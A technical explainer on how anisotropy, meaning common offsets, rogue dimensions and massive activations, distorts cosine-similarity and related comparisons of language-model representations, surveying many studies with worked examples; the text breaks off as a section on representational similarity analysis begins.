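# How anisotropy distorts similarity-based comparisons of model representations

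## What anisotropy is and how representations are compared

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers called the input's representation, or activation vector, at that layer. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes one vector per token, usually with several hundred to several thousand entries. Researchers compare these vectors to learn whether a model treats two sentences as alike, whether it uses the same concepts in French as in Turkish, or whether two separately trained models have developed similar concepts. The comparison usually yields a single similarity score.

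The representation vectors in most language models are anisotropic, meaning they are spread unevenly across directions. They share a large common component, and a few directions account for most of the variation between them. A similarity score can therefore reflect mostly those few directions. How much this distorts a result depends on which score researchers use and how they process the vectors beforehand.

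### A layer's activations as a matrix

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity measures, defines a model's representation at a layer as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. For example, if a layer has two neurons, four inputs might give the rows (12, 2), (8, −2), (11, −1) and (9, 1). The mean of these rows is (10, 0). Subtracting it from every row, which is called centring, leaves (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

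The covariance matrix summarizes these deviations. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, which is the average squared deviation. Here the variance is 2.5 for both neurons. Each off-diagonal entry holds the average product of the two neurons' deviations, which is 1.5. It is positive because the two neurons tend to rise and fall together.

This cloud of points varies most along the diagonal direction (1, 1), where the variance is 4, and least along (1, −1), where it is 1. These directions are the principal components. The first is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all those before it. The variances along them are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and the list of eigenvalues is its spectrum. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, which is 5 here, so the first principal component accounts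 for 80% of it.

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. Two of the inputs, with rows (12, 2) and (8, −2), have a cosine of 0.92. After centring, the rows become (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and their cosine is −1. The cosine changes because the angle is now measured from the middle of the cloud instead of the origin.

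### Comparing two models

Vectors from two different models are also hard to compare because their coordinates do not correspond. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with the matching weights in the next layer, does not change what the network computes. So there is no reason to expect neuron 17 in one model to match neuron 17 in another, and the two models may not even have the same number of neurons.

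A useful measure should ignore differences of this kind but still detect real ones. Klabunde and colleagues group the possible transformations by what they preserve. Reordering the neurons, or rotating or reflecting the whole cloud of points, keeps both the distances and the angles between inputs. Multiplying everything by one number keeps the angles. Adding the same vector to every row keeps the distances but changes the angles, so a shared offset can strongly affect cosine similarity but has no effect on Euclidean distance. A general invertible linear map preserves neither distances nor angles.

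Researchers disagree about whether a measure should also ignore such linear maps. One argument for ignoring them is that the next linear layer could undo any of them. According to the survey, Kornblith and colleagues object that once a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, such a measure would treat any two full-rank representations as identical.

Four kinds of comparison are in wide use:

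- Cosine similarity within one space compares two vectors from the same layer of the same model.
- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) builds a table of distances between all pairs of inputs for each model, the representational dissimilarity matrix or RDM, and correlates the two tables.
- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models' matrices of inner products between inputs and gives a score from 0 to 1.
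- Nearest-neighbour scores count how many of an input's closest neighbours in one model are also its closest neighbours in the other.

RSA, CKA and neighbour scores avoid the coordinate problem by comparing relations among inputs, which exist in any model regardless of how its neurons are ordered. Anisotropy still affects these methods because the relations are computed from anisotropic vectors.

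### One word for two things

In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) call a distribution isotropic when its covariance matrix is proportional to the identity matrix, which means that every direction has the same variance and no two coordinates correlate. By this definition, the four-point example is anisotropic because its variances, 4 and 1, differ. Moving its centre to the origin would not change how anisotropic it is.

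Much of the language-model literature uses "anisotropic" differently, to describe vectors that lie in a narrow cone, so that even unrelated words have high cosine similarity. In the example, the mean, (10, 0), produces the cone, and the unequal variances contribute almost nothing.

Anisotropy has two sources. One is the common offset, which is the mean vector that all representations at a layer share. The other is uneven variance, where a few directions have much more variance than the rest. Either can occur alone. A spherical cloud of points far from the origin has a large offset but equal variance in every direction, and an elongated cloud centred on the origin has very unequal variance but no offset.

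Correcting one may leave the other unchanged. Centring the example removes the offset but leaves the variances at 4 and 1. Rudman and Eickhoff found this with CosReg, a training penalty that an earlier group designed to make representations more isotropic by lowering their average cosine similarity. CosReg shifted the mean of the vectors but did not change isotropy in the covariance sense.

Some papers use a definition that mixes the two. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measure anisotropy as the share of the activation matrix's total squared size that lies along its single largest direction, without centring first. For an uncentred matrix $X$ with $n$ rows, mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$,

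$$\tfrac{1}{n}X^\top X = \Sigma + \mu\mu^\top,$$

so the offset enters as if it were one more direction of variance. In the example this share is 98%, and the direction it belongs to is almost exactly that of the mean. The first principal component, at 45 degrees to it, plays hardly any part.

The same thing happens in trained models. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model, because extreme activation values were disrupting their 4-bit training. In a deep layer, the mean vector had a cosine of about 0.99 with the largest uncentred direction, and the offset generally grew during training. A reported "dominant direction" may therefore just be the mean if the matrix was not centred.

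### Gauges of anisotropy

The commonest gauge is the mean random cosine, the average cosine similarity between representations of unrelated inputs. It has a simple geometric meaning. Scale every vector to length one and call the results $u_1, \dots, u_n$. The squared length of their mean is

$$\Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i\Big\|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j u_i\cdot u_j .$$

For unit vectors, each dot product is a cosine, so the right-hand side is the average cosine over all pairs, including each vector paired with itself. In the example, this average is 0.97, or 0.96 without the self-pairs. With thousands of vectors, the difference is negligible.

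Average random cosine therefore measures how far the mean of the unit vectors lies from the origin, and its formula has no separate term for the spread around that mean. If the offset has length $a$ and a typical deviation from it has length $s$, the average random cosine is roughly $a^2/(a^2+s^2)$. After centring, it drops to exactly 0 in the example. In a lopsided cloud a little remains, because centring makes the raw vectors average to zero, but not necessarily their unit-length versions. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) raised this problem in *IsoScore*, arguing that average random cosine is not an appropriate measure of isotropy at all. They are right about isotropy in the covariance sense, but average random cosine is still a good measure of the offset.

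Gauges of uneven variance start from the spectrum. One counts the principal components needed to hold 98% of the variance. Another is the participation ratio, the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

For the spectrum (4, 1) this is 25/17, or about 1.47. Two equal eigenvalues would give 2, and a single non-zero eigenvalue would give 1, so the ratio works as an effective number of dimensions.

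IsoScore, the alternative that Rudman, Gillman and colleagues proposed, looks more elaborate. It rescales the $d$ eigenvalues to a fixed length, takes their distance from a perfectly flat spectrum, and converts that distance to a scale on which 1 is flat and 0 means that one direction holds everything. Work through the algebra of the version that Rudman and Eickhoff print, though, and nearly all of it cancels. What remains is

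$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{\text{PR}-1}{d-1},$$

so for a given number of dimensions the two gauges carry the same information. The component count does not carry it, as three spectra show.

| Spectrum | Components for 98% | Participation ratio | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 2 of 2 | 1.47 | 0.47 |
| 10, 6, 4, 4, then 764 ones | 753 of 768 | 666 | 0.87 |
| 1,000, then 999 ones | 961 of 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.003 |

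The 768-dimensional spectrum is Rudman and Eickhoff's own test case, for which they give 0.86. In the last row, a single direction accounts for half the variance and the participation ratio falls to 4, yet the component count is still 961 because the other half is spread thinly over all the other directions. A high component count therefore does not rule out dominant directions, although a low count is good evidence of them.

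All the spectral measures also need enough data. The covariance matrix of a sample of $n$ vectors has at most $n-1$ non-zero eigenvalues after centring, so a few hundred sentences will make the variance in a space of several thousand dimensions look more uneven than it is. Rudman and Eickhoff showed that IsoScore systematically underestimates isotropy when the sample is small relative to the dimension. They correct for this by blending in a covariance matrix from a much larger sample.

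### Values in current models

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, report both kinds of gauge for 21 base models, at the layer where each model's languages overlap most. They estimate the mean random cosine from 5,000 random pairs. Six of the models give a fair idea of the range:

| Model | Vector length | Mean random cosine | Components for 98% |
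|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 1,024 | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 4,096 | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 2,048 | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2,048 | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same mean random cosine, so they are equally anisotropic by that measure. But two directions at most account for 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B (the procedure never reports fewer than two), while 3,477 are needed in OPT-6.7B. Centring would affect the two models very differently. The cosine also varies with depth. In most of these families, it rises quickly after the input, stays high through the middle layers and drops sharply in the last two layers.

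*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures the offset directly. It averages each token's vectors over many contexts, then finds the centre of these averages. The centre's distance from the origin grows from 35 to 379 across the layers of GPT-2, and from 25 to 424 across the layers of Google's Gemma-2. In GPT-2, a typical token average lies about 0.8 times that distance from the centre in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times at the last layer. By the rough formula above, these ratios correspond to mean random cosines of about 0.6 and 0.9. In Gemma-2's deeper layers, the ratio settles at 0.6 to 0.7.

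Some figures are lower. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares only the last token's vector from different prompts and finds an average cosine of around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, and around 0.8 in a Pythia model. It also explains that another group saw cosines rise with depth in Llama because that group compared tokens within one prompt, which influence each other as the model processes them. A mean random cosine is close to meaningless unless it is reported with which tokens were compared.

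How the vectors are averaged can matter even more. *Lost in State Space* (2026) studied Mamba, a language model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. The raw final states for ten unrelated sentences had a mean cosine similarity of 0.9999, and the states for a sentence about a cat and one about quantum entanglement differed only in the third or fourth decimal place. Averaging the model's token outputs instead gave a mean cosine similarity of 0.453.

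Anisotropy can also differ greatly between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares the token embeddings of six large models (the vectors each model stores for the entries in its vocabulary) and finds about 60 times more anisotropy in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B than in the next most anisotropic model. Some of the variation may come from the training recipe rather than from what a model has learned about language. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) finds that effective rank, another measure of how many of its dimensions a matrix uses, depends strongly on batch size and weight decay, two routine training settings.

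Raw cosines from different model families are therefore not on the same scale. To address this, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, estimate the mean random cosine $\mu$ separately for each layer and replace a cosine $s$ with $(s-\mu)/(1-\mu)$. A cosine of 0.95 then becomes 0.5 where $\mu$ is 0.9, and 0.94 where $\mu$ is 0.2.

### Proposed causes

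The oldest explanation for anisotropy is word frequency. In 2018 Mu and Viswanath observed that word embeddings share a dominant mean and a few top components. *Kronecker Embeddings* summarises their result as showing that these encode frequency more than meaning. Gao and colleagues argued in 2019 that rare tokens cause the anisotropy. Each training step pulls the embedding of the correct next token towards the model's current hidden state and pushes all the others away. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly all of its updates push it away. Biś and colleagues added in 2021 that the effect is mostly a shift common to the embeddings, and that subtracting the mean leaves them close to isotropic.

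Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, showed that this account is incomplete. The pull on the correct token has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it, and the push on each other token is proportional to that token's probability. Since the probabilities sum to one, the pull and the pushes cancel exactly, so plain gradient descent moves individual embeddings without changing their mean.

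Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, breaks the cancellation. It divides each token's update by a running estimate of the size of that token's past gradients. The estimate is smaller for rare tokens, so their updates become relatively larger. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this by giving all tokens the same divisor. In models of 125 to 760 million parameters, the ratio of the mean embedding's length to the average length of an embedding fell from 0.63–0.82 to 0.01–0.03. This is strong causal evidence, but it concerns the embedding table and not the hidden layers, where most similarity studies take their vectors.

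Token frequency is still related to how embeddings vary in newer models. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tracked embeddings across training checkpoints and found that those of frequent tokens vary less around their average position, with a correlation of about −0.5 in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models. In EuroBERT, whose developers balanced its training data across languages, the correlation was −0.2 for the smaller model and slightly positive for the larger. Bernas and colleagues' own theory is that training amplifies the few directions along which the data already vary locally, and the gradients they measured were concentrated in such directions.

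A different explanation starts from self-attention, the operation by which a transformer lets each token draw on others, weighting them by dot products between "query" and "key" vectors. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, reasoned that if rare words were the only cause, models that read characters or bytes should be much less anisotropic. They were not, and some were more anisotropic. Speech models had average cosines of at least 0.2 in every layer. Even an untrained transformer block gave outputs slightly more alike than its inputs. During training, the average query and the average key drifted along a shared line, which enlarges their dot products and lets attention focus sharply on particular tokens. Adding a large enough common offset to the inputs of an untrained block also made its attention sharper. The paper suggests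 that in training, the need for sharp attention instead causes the drift, but the evidence for this is only that the two developed together.

The most recent candidate is massive activations, where the first token's vector becomes far longer than all the others in the middle layers of many models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that this alone forces a dominant direction. If the first token's squared length is $c$ times the summed squared lengths of the rest, the largest uncentred direction holds at least $c/(c+1)$ of the total squared length. A first token 100 times as long as each of 99 others makes that share at least 99%, whatever the text. When they removed one component's contribution to the first token in LLaMA3 8B, the collapse onto one direction disappeared. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the effect to a single layer, after which the first token's vector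 is nearly the same for every input.

This cause can produce either kind of anisotropy, depending on how a researcher builds the matrix. With one row per token, the giant vector is an outlier that creates a direction of very high variance, which centring does not remove. With one row per sentence, averaged over tokens, it adds nearly the same large offset to every row. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) encountered the averaged version while debugging. Cosines were about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random pairs, until he dropped the first token.

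### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

Machina and Mercer (2024) responded to Godey and colleagues with *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*. Their counterexample is the larger Pythia models, whose embedding spaces they found to be isotropic. They traced this to the final layer norm, the last rescaling step before the model predicts a token. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* reports a cosine of 0.8 for Pythia, but that figure leaves out the last layer. The two measurements could both be correct if the model keeps its vectors in a narrow cone through most of its layers and spreads them out at the end.

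The wider evidence counts against calling anisotropy strictly "inherent" to attention. Godey and colleagues found low average cosines throughout two vision transformers, MiT and ViT, so attention does not guarantee a cone. Cones also occur in models without attention. Mamba's raw states have the most extreme cosine of any reported here, and ResNet-50, a convolutional image model, is anisotropic in its earlier layers. But a strong shared offset is common enough in the middle layers of language transformers that a researcher should assume one until a measurement shows otherwise.

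## How a few dimensions dominate cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is a sum of contributions, one from each coordinate. Two inputs with activations (12, 2) and (8, −2) have a cosine of 0.92, with 0.96 from the first coordinate and −0.04 from the second. Their second coordinates have opposite signs but are too small to change the total much. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, one can outweigh the other 4,095 in the same way.

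A coordinate can dominate cosine similarity in two ways, with quite different consequences for a similarity study. A coordinate whose mean is far from zero can add nearly the same large amount to every cosine. One with a large variance can add amounts that vary so much between pairs that they obscure differences in the other coordinates.

### A common offset raises every score

Suppose every representation is the sum of a common offset with squared length 9 and an individual part with squared length 1, at right angles to the offset. Each vector then has squared length 10. If the individual parts of two inputs are $a$ and $b$, their cosine is

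$$\frac{9+a\cdot b}{10}.$$

Two unrelated inputs, with $a\cdot b=0$, have a cosine of 0.90. Two related inputs, with $a\cdot b=0.5$, have a cosine of 0.95, and two inputs whose individual parts point in opposite directions still have a cosine of 0.80. Centring removes the offset, and the three cosines become 0, 0.5 and −1 respectively. The offset compresses the range of cosines from between −1 and 1 to between 0.8 and 1, so a score of 0.95 looks like near-identity when the inputs are only moderately similar.

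The raw scores still rank these pairs correctly, but only because all the individual parts have the same length. If two related inputs have individual parts with squared length 4 and dot product 2, their centred cosine is again 0.5, but their raw cosine is 11/13, or 0.85, lower than the 0.90 of the unrelated pair. When the offset is strong, inputs close to the mean have high raw cosines with all other inputs.

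Moderate offsets are easy to find. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) grouped activations into clusters and compared the cluster centres. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average cosine between centres was 0.362 before centring and 0.002 after. In the image model DinoV2, it fell from 0.298 to −0.001.

Sentence encoders, which turn a text into one vector for search or comparison, have the same problem. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared cosines from six encoders with human ratings of sentence pairs on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 for one encoder and 0.189 for another. A system that accepts every pair with a cosine above 0.8 would accept 17.5% of the test pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another, although people rated only 24.5% of the pairs above 0.8.

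All six encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, and their rank correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.81 to 0.86. Tacheny therefore left the vectors unchanged and fitted an increasing curve for each encoder that converts its cosines to the human scale. Among pairs scoring above 0.8, the share that people also rated at least 0.8 ranged from 29% to 73% across encoders before the conversion and from 79% to 86% after it. An increasing curve cannot reorder pairs, so most of the disagreement between these encoders came from differences in scale.

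### A high-variance coordinate can determine the ranking

Now take vectors with no offset. The first coordinate is 10 or −10 and each of the other 100 is 1 or −1, with every sign chosen at random with equal probability. Every vector has squared length 200. The large coordinate contributes 0.5 to the cosine if two inputs share its sign and −0.5 otherwise. The other 100 coordinates together typically add or subtract about 0.05.

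The mean cosine between random inputs is 0, which by that measure indicates no anisotropy. But two inputs that agree on 80 of the small coordinates and differ on the large one have a cosine of −0.2, while two that agree on only 40 of the small coordinates and share the large one have a cosine of 0.4. Centring does not help, because the mean is already zero. Comparing differences of means does not help either. A refusal direction computed that way is free of the offset, but a high-variance coordinate can still dominate its cosine with another direction.

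The large coordinate holds half of the total variance but accounts for 99% of the variation in cosine. Each coordinate contributes the product of its values in the two vectors, and the variance of that product is proportional to the square of the coordinate's variance. These squares are 100² = 10,000 for the large coordinate and 100 × 1² = 100 for all the others combined. For centred vectors of similar length, the standard deviation of the cosine between random inputs is about $1/\sqrt{\text{PR}}$, where PR is the participation ratio. In this example, the participation ratio is 3.96 and the standard deviation is 0.50. If all 101 coordinates had equal variance, the standard deviation would be 0.10.

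The offset and variance effects can also be written in one formula. Scale all vectors to length one, and let a coordinate then have mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. For two inputs drawn independently, its contribution to the cosine has

$$\text{mean } m^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{variance } s^4+2m^2s^2.$$

A constant coordinate has $s=0$, so it raises every cosine equally. A coordinate with mean $m=0$ doesn't change the average cosine and only adds variation. The last term shows that a large mean also amplifies the effect of the coordinate's variance.

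### Rogue dimensions in BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found both effects in the language models of the time and called the responsible coordinates "rogue dimensions". They studied BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, each with 768 coordinates per layer, along with Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector. They took 85,000 tokens from Wikipedia articles, sampled 500,000 random pairs, and averaged each coordinate's contribution to the cosine over those pairs.

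In layer 11 of XLNet, one coordinate contributed 99.6% of the average cosine similarity. In the model's last layer, the top coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. In Word2Vec and GloVe, no coordinate contributed more than 11%.

A few dimensions could account for much of the average cosine similarity by adding the same amount to every pair, which would leave the differences between pairs intact. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this by removing the dimensions that contributed most, recomputing the cosines and correlating them with the originals. The squared correlation, r², is the proportion of the variation in the original cosines that the remaining dimensions explain.

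| Model and layer | Mean random cosine | Share from top coordinate | r² without top 1 | r² without top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 28% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In BERT's layer 11 and XLNet's layer 12, the other 767 coordinates explain less than 5% of the variation in cosine. A researcher using cosine there is in effect comparing inputs on one number. (The paper also gives results for deleting five coordinates, but in every transformer layer they match the results for three to the third decimal, which looks like a slip.)

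In GPT-2's last layer, by contrast, the top coordinate contributes 76% of the average cosine, but deleting it still leaves an r² of 0.82, so it acts mostly as an offset. The next two coordinates do much more to separate the pairs. The table also shows that the mean random cosine is a poor guide to whether one coordinate dominates the comparison. The mean is much lower in BERT's layer 11 than in GPT-2's layer 12, yet a single coordinate dominates in BERT and not in GPT-2.

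Adding the same offset to every representation doesn't change the Euclidean distances between them, but coordinates with much higher variance than the rest can still dominate those distances. In layer 9 of GPT-2, distances computed with and without the three highest-variance coordinates had an r² of 0.002.

Timkey and van Schijndel found that these coordinates respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, neither of which has much to do with meaning. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between two first-position tokens was above 0.99 regardless of what the tokens were, compared with 0.62 for tokens in other positions.

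Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether models rely on the same few coordinates for their predictions, in which case a similarity score based on them might still be a fair summary. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate cosine barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT. Rogue dimensions often had more influence than ordinary coordinates, but not nearly in proportion to their share of the cosine.

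They also tested whether correcting for rogue dimensions brings cosine similarity closer to human judgement, using 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. Standardising, which puts all coordinates on the same scale, improved the agreement in every layer except BERT's early ones. Centring alone helped in most cases, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few coordinates kept their very high variance. After standardising, the last layers matched the human ratings about as well as the middle ones, so they had kept the information about word meaning that earlier studies concluded they lose.

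These four models are now old, and newer ones differ widely in how many components hold their variance. The models where one or two components dominate are those with very large activations in their middle layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that the largest activations are around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

### When other measures beat cosine

The alternative to standardising the vectors is to leave them unchanged and use a measure that is less sensitive to large coordinates. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested nineteen similarity measures on nineteen text encoders, from small sentence encoders to language models with seven billion parameters. Parupudi scored each measure by the rank correlation between its values and known labels for sentence pairs from seven datasets. Examples of these labels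 are human similarity ratings and whether two questions are duplicates.

The best alternative to cosine similarity had a larger advantage in encoders where a single coordinate held more of the total variance. In the ten encoders where the largest coordinate held less than 1%, the alternative scored only 0.001 higher than cosine on average. In the other nine, where it held more (up to 41% in GPT-2), the alternative scored 0.055 higher. Cosine averaged only 0.324 on those nine, so the relative gain was about 17%.

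The most successful measure, which gained 0.053, replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector and correlates the ranks, so even a very large coordinate counts only as the top or bottom rank. L1-type measures, which add up absolute differences instead of squared ones, also did well. In the example with 101 coordinates, the large coordinate accounts for 99% of the variation in cosine but only half of that in Manhattan distance, the plain sum of these differences.

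Parupudi's results for one family of distances show the same pattern. These distances raise each coordinate difference to a power before summing, so a higher power gives large differences more weight. On the nine encoders with a dominant coordinate, the gain over cosine fell from 0.034 at power 0.5 to 0.028 at power 1 (Manhattan) and −0.006 at power 2 (Euclidean). In the limiting case, which uses only the largest difference, it was −0.115.

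Across the nineteen encoders, the largest coordinate's share of variance predicted the gain from switching from cosine to another measure, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The linear correlation was 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2, which is an extreme point. Mean random cosine was a weaker predictor, at 0.69. For example, E5-large has a higher mean random cosine than Qwen2.5-7B (0.70 versus 0.57), but cosine works well for E5-large, whose largest coordinate holds only 0.2% of the variance. In Qwen2.5-7B, one coordinate holds 15% of the variance, and switching to another measure gains 0.067.

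Parupudi also tested the effect of removing the dominant directions. Removing the top ten principal components of the nine affected encoders raised cosine's score from 0.324 to 0.417 and eliminated 87% of the other measures' advantage over cosine. Removing ten random directions eliminated only 10%. On the ten evenly spread encoders, removing the top ten components lowered cosine's score by 0.014, because those components carried useful information. This is good evidence that the dominant directions cause the problem. But even after the correction, the affected encoders scored well below the 0.602 that cosine averaged on the evenly spread ones, so distorted cosines were only part of the reason they measured meaning poorly.

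Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, found that deleting a random half of the coordinates reduced the performance of six encoders by less than 10% on 26 retrieval and classification tasks. The loss was small mainly because many coordinates hurt performance, rather than because a few dominate the similarity score and the rest hardly affect it. When they deleted one coordinate at a time, many deletions improved the results. In E5-large, 430 of the 1,024 coordinates lowered the average classification score and 594 raised it, so a random deletion removes both kinds.

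Deleting any single coordinate changed E5-large's average score by a few ten-thousandths at most, so many of the coordinates counted as "degrading" are probably close to neutral.

In five of the six encoders, deleting outlier coordinates made no more difference than deleting the same number of other coordinates. The exception was E5-Mistral, which scored 0.651 on retrieval without its 32 outliers and 0.626 without 32 ordinary coordinates. In Parupudi's study, which used a different test, E5-Mistral was also the only encoder trained with a cosine objective that still ended up with a dominant coordinate.

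### Large coordinates that the model needs

A large coordinate may matter to the model rather than being noise. *BERT Busters* (2021) reported that disabling a few outlier dimensions, which contain less than 0.0001% of the model's parameters, significantly disrupted BERT-family models. The effect varied in other models, including GPT-2.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, examined the last layer of eight newer models. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its typical activation over 50,000 texts was among the most extreme 1% in the layer. Each model had 4 to 38 outliers. Setting these to zero cut next-word accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B, but by less than half a percentage point in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates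 never lowered accuracy by more than 0.1%.

In most of these models, the outliers push predictions toward common words. With everything else in the last layer set to zero, Pythia-12B predicted "the" or "a" for about 41% of the texts. This helps a model predict the next word, since common words are often right. But it makes the outliers a poor basis for comparing what two texts mean, because a cosine dominated by them would partly measure whether a common word is likely to come next.

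Massive activations, the giant values on the first token and a few other tokens, are a different case because they hardly vary. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) recounts that setting them to zero severely damages a model, while replacing them with their average over many inputs does little harm, so they work as constants. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) supports this with a training experiment in which a GPT-2 with explicit constants built into its attention performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations.

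Giving the model more room does not remove massive activations. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), models with 160 and 290 million parameters had a separate, protected channel for their output, and training rebuilt the massive activation inside it. These activations therefore probably serve a function. But a constant carries no information about which input the model is processing, so subtracting it from a comparison loses nothing.

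The best case for keeping dominant coordinates comes from models fine-tuned for a specific task. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight models on five two-way classification tasks, such as telling positive from negative film reviews. They then classified each sentence using only the coordinate with the highest variance, according to whether its value was above a threshold. GPT-2's average accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 79.7%, while BERT lost 16% of its performance and RoBERTa lost 19%. But even in BERT, the fifth-largest outlier was nearly sufficient for one of the tasks.

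Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff present this as a challenge to Timkey and van Schijndel, but the two results are compatible. Timkey and van Schijndel studied models before fine-tuning, when the dominant coordinates mostly reflected punctuation and position. Fine-tuning can encode the task's answer in a coordinate that was already large, so deleting that coordinate as an artefact would remove what the model learned.

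General-purpose models also depend on their ordinary coordinates much more than similarity scores suggest. When Takeshita and colleagues deleted half of the last hidden layer of Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 76% to about 1%, but it kept 85% of its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test.

### Cosines that depend on an arbitrary scale

In some models, the relative sizes of the coordinates are arbitrary. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied linear recommender models, which predict how much a user will like an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Multiplying one coordinate of every item vector by 3 and dividing the same coordinate of every user vector by 3 leaves all the predictions unchanged.

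Stretching the coordinates changes the cosines between items. Items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Stretching the first coordinate by a factor of 3 moves them to (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Stretching the second coordinate instead gives −0.8. For one version of the model, Steck and colleagues found a scaling that fits the data equally well and makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero.

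The training penalty determines whether this freedom to rescale exists. A penalty on the product of the user and item matrices allows any rescaling, while a penalty on each matrix separately, similar to ordinary weight decay, fixes the scale. That fixed scale does not necessarily make cosine a good measure of similarity.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, extended the point to small neural networks. He applied an invertible linear map to a trained network's last hidden layer and the inverse map to the output weights. On a digit-recognition task, the predictions stayed identical, but cosines changed by 0.13 on average. Cain says that about 28% of each input's ten nearest neighbours changed, but his overlap score of 0.72 is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours in the two sets combined, so only about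 2 of the 10 changed.

These results do not carry over exactly to the hidden layers of a transformer. Its normalisation steps divide each vector by a measure of its own size, so stretching one coordinate changes the input to the next layer, and new weights cannot fully undo that change. This makes each coordinate's scale less arbitrary, but next-word training does not reward meaningful cosines between hidden vectors either.

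*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from training rather than from cosine. If training keeps every vector at length one, as it does for many sentence encoders, stretching a coordinate would break that constraint, so the ambiguity disappears. Normalising the vectors after training does not help, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected their angles. The argument is sound for rescaling, but it does not address the offset. E5-large was trained with a cosine objective and its cosines rank sentences well, yet two unrelated sentences still score 0.70 on average.

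## How dominant directions affect representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two models by measuring the distances between representations of inputs within each model, then correlating the two sets of distances. Dominant directions can distort these distances and therefore the correlation.

### The procedure

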